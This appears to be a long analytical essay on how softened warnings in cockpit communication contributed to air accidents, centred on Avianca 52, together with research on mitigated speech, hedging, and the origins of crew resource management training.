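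*Crash Course* (Whipple, 2015), a thesis on the accident, argues that retellings blame the pilot and ignore United's part. The manufacturer had warned airlines in 1967 about cracked threads in this type of landing-gear cylinder, and United had not modified the one that failed. *Andor v. United Air Lines* (Rossman, 1986), an appeal judgment, records that a passenger who sued also alleged that maintenance staff had left known defects in the landing gear uncorrected. United admitted liability on the basis of the captain's negligence. Oregon's Supreme Court ruled against an award of $750,000 in punitive damages (*Andor v. United Air Lines, Inc*, 1987). Poor maintenance would help explain the gear problem, but the aircraft arrived with enough fuel for the crew to deal with it and land.

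The fuel gauges may also have contributed. In May 1978 United had replaced gauges that showed the full number of pounds with three-digit ones. The crew had to multiply the reading for each tank by 100 and the reading for the total by 1,000. The captain apparently confused the two multipliers at 1807:52, when he described one tank as "down to zero or a thousand". That gauge moved in steps of 100 lb, so he had probably seen it drop from 100 lb to zero.

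By then the mistake could hardly matter. The earlier figures were all within about 750 lb of the calculated ones. Confusing the two multipliers would have made them wrong by a factor of ten. The theory that the gauges were at fault has still persisted. In a letter published as AVweb's *Close-Up*, subtitled "A Controller's Account", one of the Portland controllers on duty that night recalls being surprised to read, 20 years later, that faulty gauges were to blame.

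The new gauges may also have made it harder to notice how quickly fuel was running out. The total-fuel gauge changed only in steps of 1,000 lb, or about four and a half minutes of flying. The engineer reported five thousand at 1746, the captain said "five" at 1748, and the engineer told the company "about five thousand" after 1752. Anyone listening would have heard the same figure three times over more than five minutes, while the engines burned at least 1,200 lb.

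## Avianca 52, 1990: "priority" instead of "emergency"

On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 052, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, missed an approach to John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, ran out of fuel and crashed into a wooded hillside on Long Island. Of the 158 people aboard, 73 died, including all three men in the cockpit.

At Tenerife and Portland, crew members gave their captain weak warnings. On Avianca 52, the captain bluntly ordered his first officer to tell air traffic control that they were in an emergency, but the first officer radioed something milder. Controllers had already left out parts of an earlier message when they handed the aircraft from one controller to the next.

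### Three holds

The flight left Medellín with about 80,500 lb of fuel, enough to reach New York in the planned 4 hours 40 minutes and then divert to Boston, its alternate airport. But Kennedy had fog, low cloud and strong winds. Only one runway was usable for landing, and pilots repeatedly had to break off their approaches and try again. According to the NTSB's accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), controllers made the aircraft circle for a total of 1 hour 17 minutes, with 19 minutes over Norfolk, Virginia, 29 near Atlantic City and 29 at CAMRN, a navigation point 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy.

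During the second hold, the first officer asked about delays at Boston. A controller told him that Boston was accepting traffic and that the plane might have to circle for up to 30 more minutes before landing at Kennedy. The crew chose Kennedy. *Six Hours and 26 Minutes into a Four Hour, 40 Minute Flight* (Duke, 1992) estimates that they then had about 14,000 lb of fuel, roughly what they needed to reach Boston and hold there for half an hour. Another long hold near New York would therefore rule Boston out. Boston was already a poor alternative, with cloud down to the ground and visibility of an eighth of a mile.

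The crew may also have misread the controllers' estimates. Each hold came with an "expect further clearance" time, which tells pilots when to start their approach if the radio fails. At CAMRN, controllers gave the crew 2030, then 2039, then 2105. The NTSB suggests that they took the earlier times as promises and kept circling on fuel they needed to reach Boston. They could have asked a company dispatcher for help but never did. Pan Am crews waiting for Kennedy that evening agreed with their dispatchers on exactly when they would stop waiting and divert.

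### What the second controller missed

At 2044, when the first officer heard the 2105 estimate, he told the controller, "I think we need priority." The first engine failed 48 minutes later. The controller asked how long they could hold and what their alternate was. The first officer answered that they could hold for about five minutes. When the controller asked again about the alternate, he said, "it was Boston but we can't do it now," and added, "we run out of fuel now."

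A second controller was listening to arrange the aircraft's transfer to approach control, which guides arrivals towards the runway. He began phoning approach control around when the first officer was explaining about Boston, and later said he hadn't heard part of that transmission. In a 17-second call, he told approach control that Avianca "can only do 5 more minutes in the hold" and asked whether they would take it or he should "set him up for his alternate". The approach controller asked about the aircraft's speed and accepted it.

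The five minutes were the only part of the first officer's message that reached approach control. The controller who called didn't mention the request for priority or the fuel, and by offering to send the aircraft to its alternate airport, he implied that it could still get there. He passed on what the next controller needed to decide whether to take the aircraft, and the omissions had little to do with politeness. A warning can lose most of its content this way without anyone trying to soften it.

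The first controller had heard everything, but he didn't check what his colleague had passed on, and no rule required him to. Both men understood "five minutes" as the time left before the flight had to divert. They cleared it towards Kennedy within a minute and thought they had given it the priority the crew had asked for.

Approach control therefore treated the flight as routine. At 2054 a controller sent it in a full circle to make space for other traffic, and the first officer accepted without comment. The crew still believed they were getting special treatment. At 2109 the flight engineer said in Spanish, "They already know that we are in bad condition," and then, "They are giving us priority."

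### After the missed approach

The captain flew the approach badly in shifting winds, came down to about 200 feet without seeing the runway, and abandoned the approach at 2123. The table shows what the first officer then told the controllers. The quotations come from the NTSB's transcripts, with the captain's words translated from Spanish.

| Time | What prompted the call | First officer, on the radio | Controller's response | Time until first engine failed |
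|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2124:08 | Captain: "Tell them we are in emergency" | "We'll try once again we're running out of fuel" | "Okay" | 8½ minutes |
| 2125:10 | Captain: "Advise him we don't have fuel" | "We're running out of fuel sir" | "Okay", and a new heading | 7½ minutes |
| 2126:43 | Controller's offer of a long circuit | "I guess so thank you very much" | None | 6 minutes |
| 2129:11 | None recorded | "Can you give us a final now" | "Affirmative sir", and a turn to the north-east | 3½ minutes |
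| 2130:36 | Controller's instruction to climb | "Negative sir we just running out of fuel" | "Okay", and another turn | 2 minutes |
| 2132:49 | Two engines had failed | "We need priority please" | A turn towards the final approach | None |

The first officer turned the captain's command into a hint and put it at the end of a routine reply about the aircraft's heading, so the tower controller's "Okay" could have been an answer to any part of that reply.

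At 2124:22 the captain repeated the order: "Advise him we are emergency." Four seconds later he asked, "Did you tell him?" The first officer said, "Yes sir, I already advised him." But he had not used the word "emergency," and he did not call the tower again about fuel after the second order. The captain could have noticed the omission, because moments earlier the first officer had told him in Spanish what he had radioed, and had mentioned trying again but not an emergency.

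The tower and approach control discussed the missed approach by phone and put it down to "the weather thing". Neither mentioned fuel, so the first officer had to raise it again with the approach controller, and he used almost the same words as before.

That controller then proposed taking the aircraft about 15 miles north-east before turning it back, and asked directly, "Is that fine with you and your fuel?" The crew's reply began with "I guess so", which expressed some doubt, but ended the discussion with "thank you very much". Flying 15 miles out and 15 back would take about 12 minutes at 150 knots, ignoring wind, and the first engine had six minutes of fuel left.

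The answer may have been an honest guess. Investigators who tested the total-fuel gauge found that it had been reading about 2,700 lb when the electrical power failed, although the tanks were practically empty. This was within the gauge's permitted error. At the 707's normal burn rate while holding at low altitude, about 154 lb a minute, 2,700 lb would last more than 17 minutes. If the gauge was wrong by the same amount when the controller made his offer, it was showing about 3,600 lb, which would have been enough for the long circuit. But two of the four tank gauges were reading much closer to zero by the end, and the captain had just said that they had no fuel, so it isn't clear which figures the first officer had in mind.

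The approach controller understood part of the problem. At 2129, approach control told the tower that Avianca "says he can't go around so we'll give him plenty of room". More room between aircraft made another missed approach less likely, but it also lengthened the flight. That would have been sensible if the crew could make only one more attempt, but it was disastrous with three minutes of fuel left. As at Portland, nobody had said how many minutes of fuel remained.

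The message was weakened once more at the end. The first officer reported losing two engines, and less than half a minute later approach control told the tower that Avianca had "lost an engine".

### What the three terms meant

The controllers' handbook defined "priority" as "precedence, established by order of urgency or importance", but no rule specified what a controller had to do on hearing the word. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the FAA, reports that controllers said they would do their utmost for a flight that asked for priority, but would respond immediately only to "Mayday", "Pan" or "emergency".

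The crew never used the milder, advisory term "minimum fuel," which meant that the aircraft could accept little or no delay on reaching its destination. According to Avianca's route manual, this was not yet an emergency and gave no right to go ahead of other traffic.

A pilot could declare an emergency by saying "Mayday" for distress, "Pan-Pan" for urgency, or simply "emergency". Once a pilot declared one, or a controller concluded that one existed, the controller had to find out what was wrong, give the maximum possible help and pass the information on to other units concerned. For Avianca, that last duty might have mattered most, because the fuel problem had dropped out of the message at that step. The FAA's *Boeing 707-321B*, a review of the accident's lessons, adds that a pilot who declares a fuel emergency expects immediate clearance to land ahead of other aircraft.

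The crew had some excuse for confusing the terms. In 1980, Boeing had advised airlines that crews very low on fuel should request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors came away from Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. But Duke quotes another instruction in Avianca's own manual, that a pilot who needed traffic priority to land safely should declare an emergency and report the remaining fuel in minutes.

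### Why the first officer never said "emergency"

Deference is the explanation closest to the research on mitigated speech. The first officer was 28 and had flown the 707 for only 64 hours. But deference to the captain should have made him follow the captain's order, so this explanation works only if he was deferring to the controllers. The best evidence for that is the flight engineer's remark after the controller offered the long circuit, which Duke quotes from the recording: "The guy is angry." A crew who thought they had annoyed a busy controller might well hesitate to press him. Malcolm Gladwell's *Outliers* also cites Colombian attitudes to authority. The first officer's "sir" and "thank you" are weaker evidence, because the controllers called him "sir" too. He also said "negative" to an instruction to climb, which suggests less deference, although he immediately took it back.

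Pilots may also avoid the word "emergency" because of the consequences. FAA officials told investigators that a pilot who declared such an emergency would have to write a report and might face questions, but would not be punished without cause. Nothing on the tape shows that this crew was thinking about those consequences.

The NTSB blamed much of the failure on the crew's limited English and poor knowledge of standard terms. This explanation fits the captain better than the first officer. The captain's English was weak, which probably kept him from noticing that the first officer had not relayed his order to the tower as given. But the NTSB found that the first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him. He can't have lacked the word he needed either, since the captain had just said *emergencia*.

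There is good evidence that the crew were tired and stressed. The autopilot had a history of faults, and the captain may have flown by hand all the way from Medellín. During the final approach he asked nine times for someone to repeat an instruction or confirm a setting, and told the first officer to speak louder. The first officer made mistakes too. At 2125 he correctly repeated a heading of 080 degrees to the controller, then told the captain it was 180. Overload could explain why the first officer ran the fuel message together with routine replies and why the captain didn't check it, but it doesn't explain particularly well why the first officer said "priority" instead of "emergency".

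The NTSB listed the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on this point because "Mayday" and "emergency" already existed and were sufficient. Confusing terminology is a good explanation for the first request, at 2044, when the first officer may have thought he was asking for emergency treatment. It is a weaker one for what he said after the missed approach, when the captain had told him to say "emergency".

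The evidence suggests that the first officer may simply have believed that controllers had been treating the flight as an emergency since 2046. If so, "we're running out of fuel" was a reminder, "I already advised him" was true as far as he knew, and his mild wording may have come from misplaced confidence at least as much as from fear of giving offence. The conversation at 2109 supports this reading, because all three men seem to have accepted that they were getting priority. The tape can't settle the matter because it begins at 2053, after the crew had left the last hold, and doesn't include what they said to one another when they first asked for priority.

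### How much blame belonged on the ground

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage their fuel and to communicate an emergency before the fuel ran out. It listed terminology, the crew's failure to use a dispatcher, and the FAA's inadequate management of traffic as contributing factors. It also found that windshear, fatigue and stress had led to the missed approach.

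The traffic problem had begun that morning, when FAA planners set Kennedy's arrival rate at 33 aircraft an hour. The airport's engineering standards allowed only 23 or 24 on the single runways the planners were considering, but they expected cancellations to make up some of the difference. A specialist at New York approach control had wanted about 28. Flights from abroad were exempt from ground delays, so Avianca 52 waited in the air. Duke counts 22 missed approaches at Kennedy that afternoon and evening, and at least 23 diversions.

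These delays explain why the aircraft was short of fuel, but not why nobody on the ground knew how short. Congestion may have contributed to that too, by leaving controllers little time to ask questions and making talk of low fuel seem ordinary. Another aircraft had just missed its approach and its captain had expressed concern about fuel, but it had landed safely on the second attempt.

Colombia's civil aviation authority thought the NTSB had been too lenient with the controllers. In comments printed as Appendix F of the accident report, it asked for the probable cause to include "the inadequate handling of the flight itself". It argued that approach control should not have accepted an aircraft it had no space for, because a refusal would have made the crew's situation less ambiguous. Pilots expected no further holding once they were in approach control's airspace, so in its view the full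 circle at 2054 was another hold, imposed without warning after the crew had requested priority. The authority also complained that the tower had not passed on reports of visibility and windshear, and had attached no special meaning to "running out of fuel".

The NTSB did not change its finding. It judged that the controllers had acted properly given what they knew, but conceded that they might have cleared up the confusion by asking questions. Board member Jim Burnett accepted the probable cause but voted against the report because he thought it dealt inadequately with air traffic control. He, too, criticised the tower for failing to pass on the remark about fuel.

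Colombia's strongest point is that controllers had a duty to clarify confusing messages, and "we run out of fuel now" was certainly confusing. The argument about the circle is weaker, because the crew could also tell from the instruction that they were not getting priority, and they had half an hour to object.

Declaring an emergency at CAMRN would probably have saved the flight. Even with routine handling, the aircraft reached the runway with about nine minutes of fuel, and a direct route would have left much more for a second attempt. After the missed approach, the odds were far worse. The NTSB thought the accident may already have been inevitable, while Duke thinks a shortened circuit might have worked. Eight and a half minutes at 150 knots is about 21 nautical miles, enough for a tight circuit, but the captain would still have had to find a runway he had just failed to see.

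### "Minimum fuel" and "Mayday fuel"

Within a month of the crash, the NTSB urged the FAA to brief all controllers on the accident and stress that they must ask about unclear messages that might mean an emergency. The FAA did so. In 1991 the NTSB also asked the FAA to work with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, on fuel terms that pilots and controllers everywhere would understand. The NTSB suggested, for example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean that the tanks would be dry in 20 minutes.

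Since 2012, ICAO's standards have included two fixed calls for low fuel. Both depend on the final reserve, which for a jet is 30 minutes of flying. A captain committed to landing at a particular airport must declare "minimum fuel" if any further change to the clearance could mean landing with less than that reserve. This call warns controllers but does not entitle the flight to priority. If the captain calculates that the aircraft will land with less than the reserve even at the nearest safe airport, the captain must declare an emergency by calling "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel".

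Both calls remain the international standard. US practice leaves more to the pilot. According to the FAA, no regulation specifies exactly when a pilot must declare minimum fuel or a fuel emergency, and airlines usually provide their own guidance.

Under ICAO's rule, the Avianca crew would have had to call "Mayday fuel" by 2054 at the latest, when the controller sent them round in a circle. They had 38 minutes of fuel left and could not have landed within eight minutes. The rule replaces a judgement about how worried to sound with a calculation, which should help a pilot who is unsure or reluctant to make a fuss. It still relies on the crew to do the calculation, on gauges that may be wrong, and on whoever is working the radio to say "Mayday fuel".

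## What transcript studies and experiments show about softened warnings

No single accident can show that a captain ignored a warning because of its wording. At Tenerife, Portland and New York, workload, misunderstanding and preoccupation were also plausible explanations. Researchers have therefore looked for general patterns, first by counting softened remarks across several recordings and later by asking pilots how they would word a correction.

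### Softened remarks in eight accidents

Goguen and colleagues studied the transcripts of eight airline accidents from 1972 to 1982, among them United 173 and the Air Florida crash in Washington. They divided the conversations into 1,725 speech acts, such as requests, reports and acknowledgements. They coded each for twelve features, including who was speaking to whom, whether the topic was new and how much the speaker softened the wording.

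The researchers' scale of wording had four levels: aggravated, direct, slightly mitigated and highly mitigated. To check the scale, they explained it to six airline crew members and had them score 31 remarks. The crew members' average agreement with the researchers was 0.801, just above the 0.80 the researchers required.

They formed their hypotheses from two transcripts, United 173 and a Texas International flight that crashed at Mena, Arkansas, in 1973. They then tested the hypotheses on the other six, because a pattern found in a recording will fit that recording, and pooled all eight. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Smaller values are stronger evidence of a real difference.

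| Finding | Six test transcripts | Two formulation transcripts | All eight | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to superiors were more mitigated than requests to subordinates | 0.009 | 0.32 | 0.022 | 254 |
| Requests were less mitigated in recognised emergencies | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.0003 | 278 |
| Requests were less mitigated in recognised problems | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.047 | 278 |
| New topics that failed were more mitigated | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.0064 | 266 |
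| Suggestions that the captain did not adopt were more mitigated | 0.002 | about 0.2 | 0.008 | 62 |

An emergency counts as recognised once the whole crew attends to the situation that led to the accident. A recognised problem is anything the crew treats as abnormal and potentially dangerous. A topic fails if nobody else follows it up.

The result for emergencies means that wording tends to be softer before the whole crew has seen the danger, when a warning could do the most good. Goguen and his co-authors also found that crews planned and explained more when they recognised a problem but less when they recognised an emergency. If a captain misses a soft early warning, the crew may lose its best chance to think the problem through together.

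Rank made only a small difference to the average wording. The researchers don't give the average scores, but in the six test transcripts the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.52 of a step on the scale. Their test statistic, *t*, was 2.38 for 138 requests. If about half of those requests went to superiors, the difference was

2.38 × 0.52 × √(1/69 + 1/69) ≈ 0.2

or a fifth of a step. Subordinates spoke a little more softly on average, and plenty of their requests must have been as direct as the captain's.

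### How far to trust the counts

The result for rank did not hold in the two formulation transcripts alone. Goguen and colleagues suggest that these contained too few requests. But going by the pooled total, they contained 116, not many fewer than the 138 in the test group. The first officer on one of those flights, United 173, called the captain "buddy", and rank may have mattered less to the wording on both.

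The evidence on failed topics is also weaker than it looks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.01 for the six test transcripts, but their *t* of 1.65 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. If that *t* is correct, the clearer evidence comes from the two transcripts that originally suggested the idea.

The measure of failure is also lenient toward captains. If any reply on the same topic counts as a follow-up, the Air Florida captain's "Yeah" to the remark about icicles would probably count as a success. The result for suggestions is more relevant to accidents because it measures whether the captain agreed to act, but it is based on only 62 cases.

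All of these p-values were calculated as if the speech acts were independent, but the 1,725 speech acts came from only 25 speakers. Someone who speaks softly once will probably do so again, so ten requests from one person provide less evidence than one request from each of ten people. A standard correction divides *t* by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of requests per speaker and *r* is the correlation between requests by the same speaker. With 254 requests, *m* is about 10. If *r* were only 0.1, the pooled *t* for rank would fall from 2.01 to about 1.45, and p would rise from 0.022 to about 0.07.

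The researchers partly answered this by comparing the most talkative speaker of each rank with his colleagues, and found no significant difference in how much they softened their speech. They also argued that an utterance influences only the next few, though nobody had formally tested this for speech acts.

The choice of flights is harder to defend. All eight ended in accidents, and the researchers picked transcripts in which the crew's coordination had visibly broken down. They argue that this could not have affected how softly people spoke, but soft speech may have contributed to the breakdowns. If so, the sample favours flights on which soft speech failed. These transcripts also cannot show how often captains adopt softly worded suggestions on flights that land safely.

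Even a perfect sample of transcripts would show only a correlation between soft wording and rejection. First officers tend to put an idea softly when it is poor, or when it is good but they are unsure of it, so a captain may turn down a softened suggestion because the idea is poor. To separate the effect of wording from that of merit, researchers need an experiment in which captains hear the same suggestion in different words. Goguen and his colleagues recognised the limits of accident data and proposed training some simulator crews to speak more directly, then measuring whether they flew better.

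### Polite crews that flew well

Krifka and colleagues thought the eight accidents were too different from one another and the categories of speech too coarse. They turned to NASA's 1987 recordings of Boeing 727 crews in a simulator, where every crew faced a roughly similar series of faults, such as a jammed stabilizer. Experts had rated each crew's performance. The researchers fully analysed five of the 17 flights, chosen from the best- and worst-rated crews. These five contained about nine hours of conversation.

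The poorly rated crews used more commands. The well-rated crews were slightly more polite, asked slightly more questions and got answers to more of them. When the workload was high, the well-rated crews became less polite and the poorly rated crews became more polite. The researchers say that five crews are far too few for statistical significance, but the results count against a simple rule that blunter is better. The well-rated crews may have been polite most of the time and saved plain speech for when they were busy.

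In the best-rated crew, the first officer told the captain, "I'm worried about the gas," and said how many pounds an hour they were burning. The captain told him twice not to worry, then added, "I'll tell you when to worry." Krifka and his co-authors admire this reply for focusing the crew. If the flight had run out of fuel, investigators would probably have quoted it as a fatal dismissal. Researchers who study only accidents miss exchanges like this one that end safely.

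### How captains and first officers word a correction

Fischer and Orasanu avoided some of these problems in the study behind their six-step ladder by giving every pilot the same incidents. They recruited 157 men from three American airlines, 69 captains and 88 first officers. Each man read eight short descriptions of flights on which the other pilot, who was flying, was making a mistake. Captains read about mistakes by first officers, and first officers read about the same mistakes by captains. Two people independently sorted a quarter of the written answers and agreed on 90% of them.

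Captains mostly gave commands, and did so three times as often as first officers. First officers mostly hinted, and did so three times as often as captains. When pilots proposed to do something themselves, such as call air traffic control, captains announced it 91% of the time, while first officers asked permission 57% of the time.

Both ranks became more direct as the risk rose. According to Fischer, commands rose from 47% of captains' requests in low-risk incidents to 63% in high-risk ones. First officers' direct requests (commands, crew obligation statements and crew suggestions) rose from 24% to 47%. Crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", accounted for most of this increase, rising from 4% to 16%. Hints were still first officers' most common choice at high risk.

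These first officers had little reason to be unsure, because each description ended with a goal, such as keeping the aircraft out of an area of storms. Many hinted anyway, which is good evidence that a hint need not mean the speaker has doubts. The accident recordings could not show this, since they don't reveal how sure a speaker was.

Rank also affected how directly women spoke. Fischer and Orasanu compared 31 female pilots with men of similar experience and found that gender did not affect directness, though the women were more likely to give reasons for their requests.

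Another 376 pilots, from three European countries, did the same task in their own languages. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than American ones, so the gap between the ranks was narrower. This surprised the researchers, because surveys of pilots' attitudes had suggested that European crews were more hierarchical. In high-risk incidents, first officers from one country switched to commands as their main choice, while those from another hardly changed their wording.

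Pilots at a desk may write something braver than they would say to a captain in the air. Fischer points out that first officers might also become more direct if a captain ignored their hint, but the experiment can't show whether they would, because the pilots wrote only a first attempt. At Portland, the crew had most of an hour to try again and mainly gave more fuel figures.

### Which wordings pilots say would work on them

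Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots from a major US airline, 31 captains and 32 first officers, to imagine they had just made each of the eight mistakes. The pilots rated examples of each type of correction on a nine-point scale, by how well each would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains rated remarks by a first officer, and first officers rated remarks by a captain.

Captains rated obligation statements, preferences and hints from first officers significantly higher than commands from first officers. First officers preferred a captain who said "we need to" over one who gave an order. Direct wordings got higher ratings in high-risk incidents, but obligation statements still rated higher than commands.

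Half the pilots in each rank saw the corrections with a reason, such as a storm on the radar. They rated these as more effective than the other half rated the versions without one, and no less direct. Giving a reason seems to make a correction easier to accept without weakening it. It also lets the other pilot check whether the speaker has understood the situation.

The high rating for hints appears to contradict the transcripts, in which softer suggestions were more likely to fail, but the rating task may explain much of the conflict. The researchers defined the top of the scale as "highly appropriate to the problem while maintaining a positive crew climate", so a command that worked but caused resentment would have lost points. More importantly, the raters had just read a description of the mistake. A hint is most likely to fail when the captain hasn't noticed the problem or is thinking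 about something else. The experiment removed that risk, so it measured how willing pilots were to accept a correction they already understood.

Many of the study's hints were also strong ones, such as "Clearance was to 9000!", which leaves the listener much less to work out than "We got about three on the fuel".

The ratings are most useful for comparing obligation statements with commands, because both say plainly what should happen. Judging by that comparison, a first officer can be clear about the action without giving the captain an order. First officers ranked obligation statements among captains' best options, but captains used them for only 4% of their requests. Fischer and Orasanu suspect that pilots believe in teamwork but find it hard to break the habits of rank, and they recommend coaching with specific examples.

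### Doubt or politeness

The same hedge can express doubt or politeness. "It will possibly snow tomorrow" expresses doubt, but someone who says "you're possibly in my seat" while holding the ticket is just being polite.

*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) tested how listeners choose between these readings. In the study, 810 adults in France imagined their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" become deaf soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, participants rated how well every probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact.

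For insomnia, 17% thought that the doctor was being tactful, but for deafness, 60% did. The best-matching probability averaged 0.59 for insomnia and 0.67 for deafness, although the doctor had used the same word. The choice between doubt and tact seems to account for the difference:

| How participants read "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| The doctor was being tactful | 0.71 | 0.74 |

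The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times judged the two conditions about equally likely. The experimenters didn't assign people to see the doctor as tactful or unsure, so those who already thought the illness likely may have decided afterwards that the doctor was being kind. But the results fit the idea that listeners discount a hedge when they think it's polite and take it at face value when they think the speaker is unsure.

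These listeners tended to read more danger into a hedge when the news was worse. A captain who dismisses a hint makes the opposite mistake. The difference may be that patients know from the word "deafness" how bad the news is, so they expect the doctor to soften it. A captain can't tell how bad things are from a remark that a gauge looks low, and a captain who sees nothing serious has no reason to think the speaker is being tactful. Patients also assume that a doctor knows the answer, whereas a captain may attribute a junior colleague's hedge to inexperience.

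Speakers understate bad news for reasons besides tact. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, had 132 Americans imagine advising a friend about a used car and about some shares. Participants were to assume a 50% chance that the car would break down or the shares would lose value. They picked one of seven phrases to describe the risk, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". In about 42% of cases, they said they had been trying to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong.

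Across the two situations, 39% of the tactful answers and 44% of the self-protective ones understated the risk, compared with only 10% of the answers from people who simply wanted to inform their friend. Self-protection is a third possible reason for a hedge, so a first officer who says "it might be nothing, but" could be preparing an excuse.

This sort of vagueness can be dangerous in an aircraft emergency, though it does little harm when a friend asks about a bad haircut and hears "It's really unique!", an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*. *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* (Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, 2011) reviews evidence that politeness takes mental effort and makes it harder to know what someone means, and argues that such misunderstandings are especially likely when the stakes are high. Serious news gives people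 more reason to be polite, and a busy crew has less attention for working out what a polite remark means.

### What a hint should tell the captain

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, shows how much depends on the captain's assumptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crew members notice something odd 1,000 times and the danger is urgent in 100 of those cases. In the other 900, they hint half the time.

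When the danger is urgent, frank crews nearly always say so plainly and hint in only 10% of cases, while deferential crews hint in 90%.

| | Frank crew | Deferential crew |
|---|---|---|
| Hints when the danger is urgent | 10 | 90 |
| Hints when it is not urgent | 450 | 450 |
| All hints | 460 | 540 |
| Share of hints that concern urgent danger | 2% | 17% |

In general, if *h* is the probability that a crew hints when the danger is urgent, then

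P(urgent | hint) = 0.1*h* ÷ (0.1*h* + 0.9 × 0.5)

A hint from a frank crew lowers the probability of urgent danger from 10% to 2%, because such a crew would normally have spoken plainly if the danger were urgent. The same hint from a deferential crew raises the probability to 17%. A captain who thinks "if it were serious, he'd have said so" is reasoning correctly about a frank crew, but underestimates the danger nearly eightfold with a deferential one.

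A captain who met the crew that morning may not know which kind it is. If the two are equally likely, *h* averages 0.5, the same as the rate of hinting in non-urgent cases. The probability then stays at 10%, so the captain learns nothing about urgency from the hint.

The American first officers in Fischer's report fall between the two invented crews. Their requests were indirect (queries, preferences or hints) 76% of the time at low risk and 53% at high risk. If those rates applied in flight, and the chance of high risk again started at 10%, it would be 7% after an indirect request and 18% after a direct one. So their wording carried only a little information about risk.

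Even with a deferential crew, five hints out of six concern nothing urgent, so a captain can't abandon the plan at every hint. Asking a question takes almost no effort, but the captain has to choose it well. A controller asked Avianca 52 whether a long circuit was fine for the aircraft's fuel, and the reply began "I guess so". "How many minutes of fuel do we have?" is harder to answer with a polite hedge, because the answer has to be a number.

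### Stating doubt and urgency separately

A warning can be both doubtful and urgent, because a speaker may be unsure that a danger is real but know that, if it is, someone has to act immediately. A hint doesn't distinguish that case from a minor worry. The flight engineer at Tenerife could not be certain that Pan Am was still on the runway, but even a one-in-ten chance of hitting another 747 would be ample reason to stop.

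The table shows how a crew member could express each combination.

| | There is time to check | There is no time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is sure | "This gauge reads 200 lb high. Let's report it after we land." | "Pan Am is on the runway. Stop." |
| The speaker is unsure | "This gauge may be sticking. Let's compare it with the others at the next check." | "Stop. I think Pan Am is still on the runway." |

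"I think" does no harm in the last example because it qualifies only Pan Am's position, not the request to stop. "Maybe we should stop, if Pan Am's still there?" would weaken both. When only seconds remain, the speaker should name the action first so that the captain can start braking during the explanation.

With more time, the speaker can say what the doubt is based on and when it will be too late to resolve it. At Portland, the engineer could have said, "I'm not certain of these gauges, but if they're right we have thirteen minutes. We need to turn back now and check them on the way." The captain could then have questioned the gauges and still known the deadline.

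Numbers help, because a word like "possibly" means different things to different people. Bonnefon and Villejoubert consider numbers a much better way to communicate uncertainty. Few crew members could honestly say that they were 30% sure of something, but they can easily work out how many minutes of fuel are left. Numbers don't remove the problem entirely, since Sirota and Juanchich cite experiments in which listeners who suspected the speaker was being polite adjusted even numerical risks upwards.

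None of these researchers tested whether stating doubt and urgency separately makes captains act sooner. The nearest evidence is that pilots preferred corrections that came with a reason and thought them just as direct as those without one. Better wording also can't help a speaker who has misjudged the urgency.

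## Crew resource management: what it taught and what evaluations found

About eighteen years before Fischer and Orasanu published their ladder, airlines began teaching crews to speak up. Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how a crew shares information and work, challenges mistakes and responds to challenges. It also covers subjects such as decision-making, fatigue and stress. The law now requires it for pilots and cabin crew. Most people who take it approve of it, but its effect on safety is much harder to measure.

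### From a simulator to a legal requirement

A few organisations started early. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1995), the US military ran team training for flight crews in the 1950s, and Pan American began "crew concept training" two decades later, after a series of accidents in the Pacific. KLM had a human factors course by the late 1970s.

The main impetus for crew resource management came from NASA, whose researchers had found more than 60 jet accidents between 1968 and 1976 in which a breakdown in the crew's work played a significant part. Some captains had ignored warnings, and some crew members had kept important information to themselves. In *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors*, Ruffell Smith (1979) had airline crews fly a complete simulated flight at two levels of workload. Crews made more errors on average when they were busier, but the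 number varied greatly from crew to crew. Heart rate didn't explain the errors, but the number of days since the last flight was related to them.

Such large differences between crews on the same flight suggested that how they worked together mattered, although differences in individual skill could have produced the same result. In 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines called *Resource Management on the Flightdeck*. According to *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999), the research presented there traced the human error in most crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines left committed to new training, at first called "cockpit resource management".

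The NTSB's recommendation after United 173, which AVweb reprints, came in the same year. It called for training captains to be participative and juniors to be assertive, and each depends on the other. A more assertive flight engineer could still have got only an "Okay" from a preoccupied captain, and a more receptive captain would still have heard only a fuel figure. The NTSB could not require the training, so it asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to provide it.

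United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981. Consultants who had trained corporate managers helped design it, modelling it on the Managerial Grid, a business course by the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton. In an intensive seminar, pilots diagnosed their own management styles. Many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as "Lost on the Moon", in which players rank the supplies they would need to survive. Some pilots dismissed the training as "charm school" or resented it as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

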